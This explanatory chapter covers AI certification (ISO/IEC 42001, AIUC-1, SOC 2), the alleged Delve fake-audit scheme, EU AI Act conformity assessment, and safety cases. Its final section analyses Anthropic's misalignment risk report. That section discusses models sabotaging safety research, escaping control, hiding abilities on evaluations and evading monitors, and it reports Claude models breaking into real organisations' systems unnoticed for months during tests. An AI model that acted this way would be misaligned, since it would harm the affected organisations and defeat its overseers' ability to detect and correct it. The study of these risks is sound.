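Few hospitals can run a year-long trial before buying a chatbot, so they may ask the vendor for a certificate instead. The best-known certificate for AI companies covers ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. A management system is the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. According to ISO, the standard sets requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving such a system in any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI.

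### From standard to certificate

ISO publishes standards but leaves certification to others. Anthropic obtained a 42001 certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, an American assessment firm that, according to Anthropic (2025), the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited. The market was very new. ANAB had granted its first 42001 accreditation only in September 2024, according to Sensiba, a competing certifier.

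Separate standards apply to each of these bodies. CEN-CENELEC's report lists ISO/IEC 17011 for accreditation bodies and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for certifiers of management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for certifiers that audit against ISO/IEC 42001, because auditors of AI need specialised knowledge (ISO, 2025). Its table of contents includes auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, the length of an audit, and the suspension and withdrawal of certificates. ISO published 42006 in July 2025, six months after Anthropic received its certificate, so the first certifiers worked without final rules specific to AI.

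### What the auditor does

Before the audit, the company and the certifier agree on a scope, meaning the products, offices and teams the certificate will cover. The company also writes a statement of applicability, listing which of the standard's controls it applies and explaining why it leaves out the others.

The audit then has two stages, which the certifier ERM CVS describes in *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, an account of its own service. In stage 1, the auditor reviews the company's method for assessing AI risk, its governance and its lines of accountability. In stage 2, the auditor tests how these work in practice. For the medical chatbot, the auditor might read the developer's rule that every update needs a risk assessment in stage 1. In stage 2, the auditor might interview engineers, pick ten of the year's updates and ask to see the assessment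 for each.

If a required item is missing, the auditor records a finding. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the company must correct a major failure before the certifier can issue the certificate, but for a minor one it only needs a plan to correct it. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year and a renewal audit at the end, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained a certificate for four AI services in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later "with no findings". This phrase means the auditors found no unmet requirement in what they examined, which is usually a sample. Suppose the chatbot's developer released 200 updates in a year and skipped the risk assessment for ten of them. An auditor who checked ten updates at random would miss all ten skipped assessments almost 60% of the time.

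### Certifying a process or a product

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess its AI risks, but it sets no maximum failure rate for a medical chatbot. A developer whose chatbot misses 10% of emergencies could therefore hold the certificate.

A product certifier compares the product with a set of requirements. CEN-CENELEC's report names ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. Product certificates are more informative about safety than process certificates but harder to keep current. AI CERTs, which sells professional certifications, reports that makers may use the mark of UL, an American certifier, only for the products the certificate covers, and that UL can suspend a certificate if the product changes. AI developers change their products constantly, which is one reason to certify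 the process instead.

Anthropic described its ISO 42001 certificate as "independent validation" that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying and reducing risks. From about four months later until April 2026, its bioweapon classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations. The certificate's scope may have excluded the contractors' platforms. Even if it included them, Schellman had certified a process for finding such gaps, and a company can have such a process and still miss one.

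The lack of a certificate is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated in July, lists audits against ISO standards for information security and privacy but none against ISO 42001. A buyer can't conclude from this that OpenAI's models are riskier than Anthropic's.

### One certificate, line by line

Automation Anywhere sells AI agents and other software that automates office work. A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) certifies the company's management system under 42001.

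| What the certificate covers | What a buyer should notice |
|---|---|
| All AI-based automation products and services delivered to customers, including agents | It gives no version numbers, so a buyer cannot tell which versions existed at the time of the audit. |
| The company's own models, and outside models through Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex and two Amazon services | Each outside service can offer several models. The company could switch models without changing this line. |
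| Hosting in cloud accounts that the company manages at Amazon and Google | Software on a customer's own servers falls outside. It is unclear how the line applies to models on Microsoft's Azure. |
| Staff from engineering, product management, legal, procurement and other teams | Senior management and several departments are "restricted inclusions", a term without a definition. |
| The roles of AI provider and AI user | "AI producer", ISO's term for an organisation that develops AI, is missing, although the scope includes the company's own models. |
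| One site, the headquarters in San Jose | A buyer who depends on staff elsewhere should ask whether the auditors examined their work. |
| October 21, 2025 to October 21, 2028 | The statement of applicability dates from June 2025. |

The most important limit is in the small print, where A-LIGN writes that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified. A-LIGN also forbids the company to put the certification mark on products. Of the seven parts of a testable safety claim, the certificate includes a period and a rough description of the systems and their conditions, but no harm, threshold or level of confidence.

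ServiceNow, another seller of business software, says its certificate also covers only the management system, though the scope includes the role of AI producer.

A-LIGN's text mentions an accreditation mark but doesn't name an accreditation body, so a buyer should find out who accredited A-LIGN for this work. The buyer can also ask A-LIGN whether the certificate is still valid. Other certifiers make this easier to check, such as Schellman, whose *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search for a company or certificate number.

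### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

AIUC-1 comes closer to certifying a product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or issuing refunds. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and reliability. The controls address risks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads.

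AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate, while an audit firm collects evidence about the company's controls and writes the report. Schellman, the first such firm, says the tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the certified vendor Fin, says certification typically takes four to ten weeks and lasts 12 months, and that AIUC must retest the agent at least every three months. Other certificate holders include the coding tool Cursor and the accounting firm KPMG.

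Retesting helps because an update can break a safeguard. But if that happens on a random day, the next quarterly test is on average more than six weeks away. The thousands of scenarios are also weaker evidence than thousands of independent, randomly chosen trials would be.

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. Documentation alone can be enough for some controls in the standard's safety area. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas an outside body such as ANAB accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001.

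In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced that they would offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2 examinations. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a type II report also covers how they worked over a period. The report gives the accountant's opinion, and Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* stresses that it is not a certification.

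SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other reasonably well. If the medical chatbot could book appointments, a SOC 2 report might show that the developer restricts staff access to patients' records, and the AIUC-1 tests might show whether a malicious message could make the chatbot reveal them. Neither would show how many heart attacks the chatbot misses unless somebody added a test for that.

The AICPA and AIUC call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The SOC 2 part of the offering may soon change, as the AICPA is accepting comments on proposed revisions to its criteria until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

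### Do certificates make AI safer?

Many of the people who praise these certificates sell or hold them. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises that certification helps companies show that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for businesses to use. BSI, a British certifier, sells the audit of operational controls that certification requires. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, recommends accredited assessments, which the company provides, but warns that customers can mistake a narrow assessment for an endorsement of the whole system.

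E Com Security Solutions, a consultancy, advertises that every client it has guided to 42001 certification passed on the first attempt, and that its service typically takes two weeks. The pass rate might only mean that clients wait until they are ready. The short timeline is more worrying, because a company that has just written its procedures has few records of following them, which leaves an auditor little to examine in stage 2.

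Showing that certification reduces harm would require data on accidents or incidents. ISO promises greater trust and more consistent audits on its page about 42006, but gives no such data. A researcher could compare incidents at certified and uncertified companies, but careful companies may be more likely to seek certification. Following the same companies before and after certification would help, unless they also became better at noticing incidents.

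### The Delve reports

An audit report can also be worthless because nobody did the audit. In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused the startup Delve of selling fake compliance (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve's software prepares companies for SOC 2 examinations and for certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. The group alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then rubber-stamped.

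Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning* reports that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were essentially the same document, down to the grammatical errors. All 259 type II reports recorded no security incidents. In some cases, the auditor's conclusions were allegedly written before the client had submitted a description of its company. If so, the auditors signed conclusions about controls they had not examined.

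How unlikely the 259 clean reports are depends on how common reportable incidents are, though Cyber Matters treats the reports as almost impossible. If one company in 100 has such an incident during the period, the chance that all 259 avoid one is about 7%. If one in 20 does, the chance is less than one in 500,000. Shared wording is also weak evidence on its own, because audit firms use templates. The prewritten conclusions are much more damaging, if the allegation is true, because no honest audit could produce them.

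Each report looked like the work of an independent auditor, and the copying became obvious when somebody compared hundreds of them. A client's customers would normally see only one. A buyer of an AI product faces the same difficulty, although this case concerned information security rather than AI safety. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the legal liability.

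A month before the leak, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported accountants' concern that vendors of faster, cheaper reports were undermining SOC reporting. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports undergo peer review, in which other accountants check their work. According to the journal's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of these firms from June and contact the reviewers early.

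AIUC-1 has some protection against this kind of failure because AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so a careless auditor cannot invent the results. But the buyer then has to trust AIUC, which profits from issuing certificates.

### What certificates are good for

Despite these weaknesses, a certificate can be useful to a buyer who cannot examine the vendor themselves. A clinic with no AI specialist cannot inspect a developer's risk assessments, and a developer with 5,000 customers cannot host an audit for each one, but a single competent audit can serve them all. Because auditors apply the same published requirements to every company, a buyer can also compare vendors whose certificates have similar scopes.

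A developer must also be audited every year to keep a 42001 certificate, whereas it can leave an old system card online indefinitely. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and public registers help buyers notice if it does. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lets companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its register of cloud providers' security and assurance credentials.

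Insurers have a more direct interest in whether the checks work. AIUC insures agents that it has certified, and its founders argue that this gives them a reason to test strictly, since they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. Insurance claims could eventually provide the missing evidence about outcomes, but AIUC's claims data would not be enough, because it would cover only certified agents and include no uncertified ones for comparison.

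## How does legal conformity assessment work?

A company can sell an AI product without an ISO or AIUC-1 certificate. But if the product is a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, the provider (the company that develops it and markets it under its own name) will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling it in the EU. The assessment checks the system against the Act's own requirements, according to the current text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

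No provider has to do this yet. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the duty to December 2, 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, 16 months later than planned, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators postponed it because both the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

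### Which systems are high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A provider can conclude that its system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system, but nobody has to approve its conclusion beforehand.

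An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires a third-party assessment. In a lift, software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that decides which floor an empty cabin waits on is not, because it only saves time.

The medical chatbot would normally be high-risk as a product, because EU device law requires a notified body for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. It might also fall under Annex III, which includes the triage of emergency patients. When a system is high-risk on both grounds, the Omnibus requires the provider to follow the procedure in the product law.

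Classifying products this way leaves gaps. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Germany's accreditation body, points out that most of the product laws predate the AI Act and that lawmakers did not consider how AI might change a product's risk when writing them. It gives the example of custom-made medical software. Device law requires no notified body for such software unless it is part of an implant, even if a wrong answer could kill a patient. The AI Act therefore does not treat it as high-risk, and none of the high-risk requirements apply.

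### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system. For the chatbot, they would mean roughly this:

| Requirement | What the chatbot's provider would do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify hazards such as missed heart attacks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data governance | Check that the training and test data suit the patients who will use the chatbot |
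| Technical documentation | Describe the system, its development and its tests |
| Record-keeping | Make the chatbot log events automatically |
| Instructions | Tell clinics what the chatbot is for, how accurate it is and where it fails |
| Human oversight | Design it so that people can monitor it and step in |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and maintain it |

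Article 17 adds a duty for the company, which must run a quality management system covering design, testing, data and monitoring after sale.

The technical documentation is the main evidence in every route. It must include the system's version and intended purpose, the test methods and metrics, signed and dated test reports, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. This is more than most system cards contain, but the provider shows it to authorities and notified bodies, not the public. The Omnibus lets small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

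A complete file would cover most of the seven parts of a testable safety claim. The main exception is the threshold, because the Act sets no limit on how many emergencies a chatbot may miss.

### Who does the assessment?

Article 43 determines the route:

| System | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications fully applied | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
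| Biometrics, otherwise | Annex VII | A notified body, or a public authority if the police, immigration or asylum services will use the system |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and some other products | The product law's own procedure, plus the AI Act's requirements | Usually a notified body |
| Cars, aircraft and machinery | Separate laws for each sector | Depends on the sector |

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the requirements. It also confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documentation. In ISO/IEC terms, this is a first-party assessment that ends in a declaration.

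Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can access the training and test data and ask for more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can demand access to the model and its parameters. If the training data are inadequate, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may retest the system.

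Currently, only biometric systems can need the Annex VII procedure, and a provider of software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers assesses its own product. The Act's preamble justifies this by citing the limited experience of existing certifiers, who know product safety better than risks to fundamental rights. The Commission can extend Annex VII to other uses. Unless it does, the main outside check on these systems comes after they are on sale, when authorities can demand the documentation and investigate.

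Jacobs and colleagues point to another weakness of internal control: Annex VI has no equivalent of the notified body's repeated audits. A recruitment tool might treat men and women equally when its provider assesses it, but gradually come to favour men as it learns from recruiters' choices. The provider must monitor the tool, but no outsider regularly checks whether the provider does so.

For products, the Omnibus closed a gap that Jacobs and colleagues had criticised. The original Act sometimes let a notified body examine a product containing AI without looking at the company's quality management system, which they considered inadequate for systems that keep learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. They also warned that the Commission's proposed correction could lead to an audit of the company with no examination of the AI. The final law, published a week after their article, requires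 both an audit of the quality management system and an examination of the AI.

Some makers of high-risk products can still assess their own products without a notified body. They can do this if the product law allows self-assessment for makers that apply harmonised standards, as it does for certain boats, and if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

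### The declaration, the CE mark and later changes

After a system passes its assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the system's compliance. It keeps the declaration for ten years. The provider then adds the CE mark, which can be digital for purely digital products. Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in an EU database before selling them. The public can search much of the database, but entries for policing and migration are in a restricted section.

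A CE mark is therefore the provider's own statement, and it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone else has examined the system. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number must follow the mark, so without a number, a buyer can assume that the provider did the assessment alone. The buyer also needs to know which laws the mark covers, because a medical AI product can carry a CE mark in December 2026 for meeting the device rules without anyone having assessed it under the AI Act.

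The provider needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Offering the chatbot for babies, for example, would change its purpose. A new underlying language model might also count, because it could affect accuracy.

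Because of the word "foresee", changes to a system that keeps learning after sale do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them in the first assessment. This is sensible for small, predictable updates, since a full assessment every month would be impractical. But it also gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible. A notified body can object to a plan as vague as "the model will improve", but under internal control nobody except the provider reviews the plan in advance.

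A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without an AI Act assessment until it significantly changes the design. A clinic could therefore buy a chatbot in 2029 that has never been assessed under the Act. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030.

### What harmonised standards do

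The Act sets the requirements a provider must meet, and harmonised standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. The Commission requests these standards from the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI writes the drafts. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks the substance of each finished standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

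The citation has a legal effect called the presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that a provider that follows the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements, unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission described manufacturers that follow such standards as "automatically deemed compliant" in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. But the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, as the Commission notes in its request for the AI standards. For example, a provider that follows a cybersecurity standard still has to prove that its system is accurate.

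The standards are well behind schedule. A timetable from the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the first deadline, which the Commission later moved to August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version.

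EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to complete the process. The standards bodies adopted it in July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers only how a provider organises its work under Article 17, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that "this standard changes everything" is an exaggeration.

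A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the AI committee and 35 in development. Some of the published documents are technical reports, which give no presumption of conformity. The cybersecurity standard reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives its planned publication date as January 12, 2027. If the Commission again takes about three months, it will cite the standard in April 2027, less than eight months before the first high-risk rules apply.

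The delay also affects who does the assessments. A provider of a face recognition system can choose to assess it through internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the system's requirements. A quality management standard alone is not enough, so the provider needs a notified body until the other standards or common specifications are available.

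### Are there enough notified bodies?

To become a notified body, an organisation has to convince a national authority that it is competent and independent. The authority then notifies the Commission. The Omnibus introduced codes for what each body may assess. Eleven codes refer to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to kinds of technology. A body that wanted to assess the medical chatbot would need the codes for medical devices and generative AI. The generative AI code is very broad, since it covers image generators as well as chatbots.

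The codes have existed only since July 2026, so designation was at an early stage in December. To avoid a shortage, the Omnibus lets bodies that already assess products under laws such as the device rules also assess the AI in those products. Authorities must first have checked certain aspects of these bodies' independence and competence, and the bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028.

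According to the preamble to the Omnibus, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026. It would therefore expire about six months before most makers needed it, because the rules for products begin only in August 2028. However, the article sets only a deadline for applying, so a body might be able to continue while its application is pending. A maker planning a launch in late 2028 would be wise to ask its notified body about this well beforehand.

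If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The office must delegate the work to a notified body, which the company pays. This arrangement excludes AI in regulated products, so it mainly concerns biometrics.

### Why general-purpose models take another path

The language model inside a chatbot needs no conformity assessment of its own under the EU AI Act. An assessor checks a system against the requirements for its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model may write code for one customer and answer patients' questions for another. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), explains that the Act therefore regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

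The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing further parts of the Act on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's powers over general-purpose models date from the same day.

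Developers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because it gives no presumption of conformity. But the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Omnibus that developers may rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Under the code's safety chapter, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. External testing is not required if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. After release, signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access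 to the model to help monitor it.

This is a stricter requirement for outside testing than most Annex III systems face, but its exceptions weaken it. A new model is exempt if it is as safe as an old one, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether it is. A developer can also skip the test if too few evaluators are available, even though the shortage doesn't make the model any safer. When an external evaluator does test the model, it doesn't issue a certificate or decide whether the developer may release the model.

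The code also covers responsibilities inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Someone outside the team that built the model can then check whether the company follows its own rules, but this is still a first-party check.

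If another company builds the medical chatbot on such a model, that company must carry out the chatbot's conformity assessment. It will need information that only the model's developer has, so the Act requires a written agreement between the two covering the necessary information, technical access and help. Without this agreement, the company could test the finished chatbot but would know little about the data used to train the model.

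### How the UN rules assess automated driving

The AI Act's assessment procedures don't cover vehicles. In Europe and many other countries, a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, often under rules agreed at the United Nations. In the United States, makers instead declare that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so Waymo's crash record comes from a country without this kind of approval.

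UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. The manufacturer documents its safety concept. The approval authority or its technical service audits this concept and the manufacturer's safety management, then tests the car on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars in use and report critical incidents.

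The regulation also sets some precise limits. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car, which is travelling faster by a speed *v*. In the regulation's basic case, the automated car must avoid a crash if the time left before impact is more than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

This is the time a car needs if it reacts after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the automated car is travelling 10 metres per second (36 km/h) faster than the car ahead, it must avoid the crash whenever it has more than about 1.2 seconds before impact. An assessor can test that on a track. The AI Act sets no comparable figure for how often an AI system may miss a heart attack.

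A draft UN regulation would apply the same approach to automated driving in general. It combines an audit of the maker's safety management, a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough), track and road tests, and reporting from vehicles in use. A UN working party agreed on the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for its June session. New UN regulations take effect about six months after adoption at the earliest, so this one could not yet be in force in December.

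The UN vehicle rules require more kinds of evidence than the AI Act does. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body runs its own tests only if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and under Annex VI there may be no outside tests. But safety is also easier to assess under the vehicle rules, because motorway driving is a much narrower task than the range of uses in Annex III.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

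Critics often say that the AI Act's essential requirements are vague. Article 9 requires the provider to judge the remaining risk "acceptable", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. One provider might accept a chatbot that misses 2% of emergencies while another might accept one that misses 8%, and it is hard to tell from the Act's wording alone which of them is wrong.

A law covering exam grading, border control and medical devices cannot set one error rate for all of them, and any figure would soon be out of date. Standards can be more specific, and standards committees can revise them faster than legislators can amend the Act. These are good reasons to keep numbers out of the Act, but doing so means a standards committee may have to make choices that are not purely technical.

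In fair lending, for example, suppose two groups of 100 people apply for loans. In group A, 80 people would repay, and in group B, 50 would. In both groups, a scoring system approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It treats reliable borrowers in the two groups equally, but it approves 76 people in group A, of whom 4 default, and 55 in group B, of whom 10 default. An approved borrower in group B is therefore more than three times as likely to default as one in group A.

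The lender could equalise the default rates by being stricter with group B, but it would then reject more people in that group who would have repaid. Engineering skill cannot settle which kind of equality matters more. Requiring one of them in a standard is therefore a political choice made for every provider that follows it.

Outsiders may also find it hard to see how the committee makes such choices. All of its ongoing projects are confidential, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes to widen participation. Skipping the final vote also removed one opportunity to object. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness on November 27, 2026, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

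The standards bodies can reply that the process is open to the public's representatives. They have set up a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission also reviews every standard before citing it, and providers may prove compliance without using the standards.

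These replies are only partly convincing. Taking part doesn't guarantee an equal say, and a provider that ignores the standards gives up the presumption of conformity and, for biometrics, the option of assessing itself. The Commission's review is a safeguard against standards that contradict the Act, but it is weaker where the Act only asks for something "appropriate", because many different standards would fit that word.

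A standards committee can avoid choosing a measure of fairness or an acceptable error rate by requiring each provider to choose and justify its own. That would keep these political decisions out of the standard, but under internal control the company that wants to sell the system would make them.

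## How is evidence combined into an argument for safety?

A provider that picks its own acceptable error rate still has to explain how its tests, procedures and field data show that the system stays within it. A safety case gives this explanation as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

Safety cases come from hazardous industries. British operators of nuclear plants and large chemical works had to write them, or similar documents, before explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that offshore operators do the same, and Britain made it compulsory in 1992. Operators, who until then could mostly satisfy the regulator by following detailed rules, now had to identify the hazards of their own platforms and argue that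 those hazards were under control.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot writes a safety case. Its top claim is that version 2.1 causes at most one severe harm per million conversations with adults at home. The evidence includes a hospital's test results and follow-up calls to patients whom the chatbot told to rest. To connect this evidence to the top claim, the developer breaks the claim into smaller ones about how many conversations concern an emergency, how many emergencies the chatbot misses, and how many patients in those missed emergencies come to harm. The developer then explains why the smaller claims together imply the top claim.

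An assumption is a claim the argument relies on without proving, such as that patients who didn't answer the follow-up call fared as well as those who answered. A defeater is a reason the argument could fail even if all the evidence is accurate. In this example, the defeater is that some patients may not have answered because they had died. The developer can remove this defeater by checking death records, or leave it unresolved and make a weaker claim.

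### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a good worked example, although the company avoids the term "safety case". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run for the later reports, explains that the term might imply the company had reached a level of risk fixed in advance, whereas the report only estimates the existing level. The August report likewise has claims, arguments and evidence but no numerical threshold.

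Its section on misalignment is mainly about Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Mowshowitz quotes a definition under which a model's computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. Anthropic considers eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. For example, a model could sabotage safety research, hide flaws in the code or training data of its successors, escape the company's control, or undermine decisions in a major government.

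Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Some is already known. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, which means that it would show up across a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would then cause, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic supports its estimates with eight claims:

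| Claim | Main evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | In tests, models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, at disguising their actions and at misbehaving only at chosen moments |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The misbehaviour seen so far seemed aimed at finishing the assigned task |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the training process and alignment tests |
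| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weaker versions of the evidence for claim 3, plus the number of things a model would have to get right |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 | A model would probably need many attempts, and monitoring should catch at least one |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same safeguards, with less confidence |
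| 7. The list of threats is sufficient | A separate assessment of each of the eight routes |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Planting it unnoticed would be difficult, and few people would have a motive |

Much of this evidence is that Anthropic looked for something bad and did not find it. According to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, Anthropic made the same kind of argument in April about its earlier model Mythos Preview. It reasoned that its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment if the model had been coherently misaligned.

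The value of a clean result depends on how likely the assessment is to catch a misaligned model. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models like this one are misaligned, and the assessment catches 90 of them and never flags an aligned model. Ten misaligned models pass along with 900 aligned ones, so a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. If the assessment catches only 20 of the 100, that chance is about 8%, only slightly lower than the 10% before the assessment.

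### The claim that would do most damage

The failure of claim 1 would damage the argument more than that of any other claim, even though claim 1 doesn't correspond to any term in the formula. Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and restrain it. If models had this ability, Anthropic could not infer from the mild misbehaviour it has seen that nothing worse exists (claim 2). It could not rely on its clean experience with earlier models or on its alignment tests (claim 3), and a model might make many attempts without triggering a monitor (claim 5). Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail along with claim 1, and the first of the four limitations it lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

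The evidence for claim 1 comes from evaluations, and a model that could recognise a test and hide its abilities might do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz criticises much of the argument but thinks claim 1 is probably true for now.

Even if a model writes down what it is doing, the company can miss misbehaviour because nobody is looking. Claude models did this in the incidents in which they broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress objected that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and said it had found nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth incident, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months.

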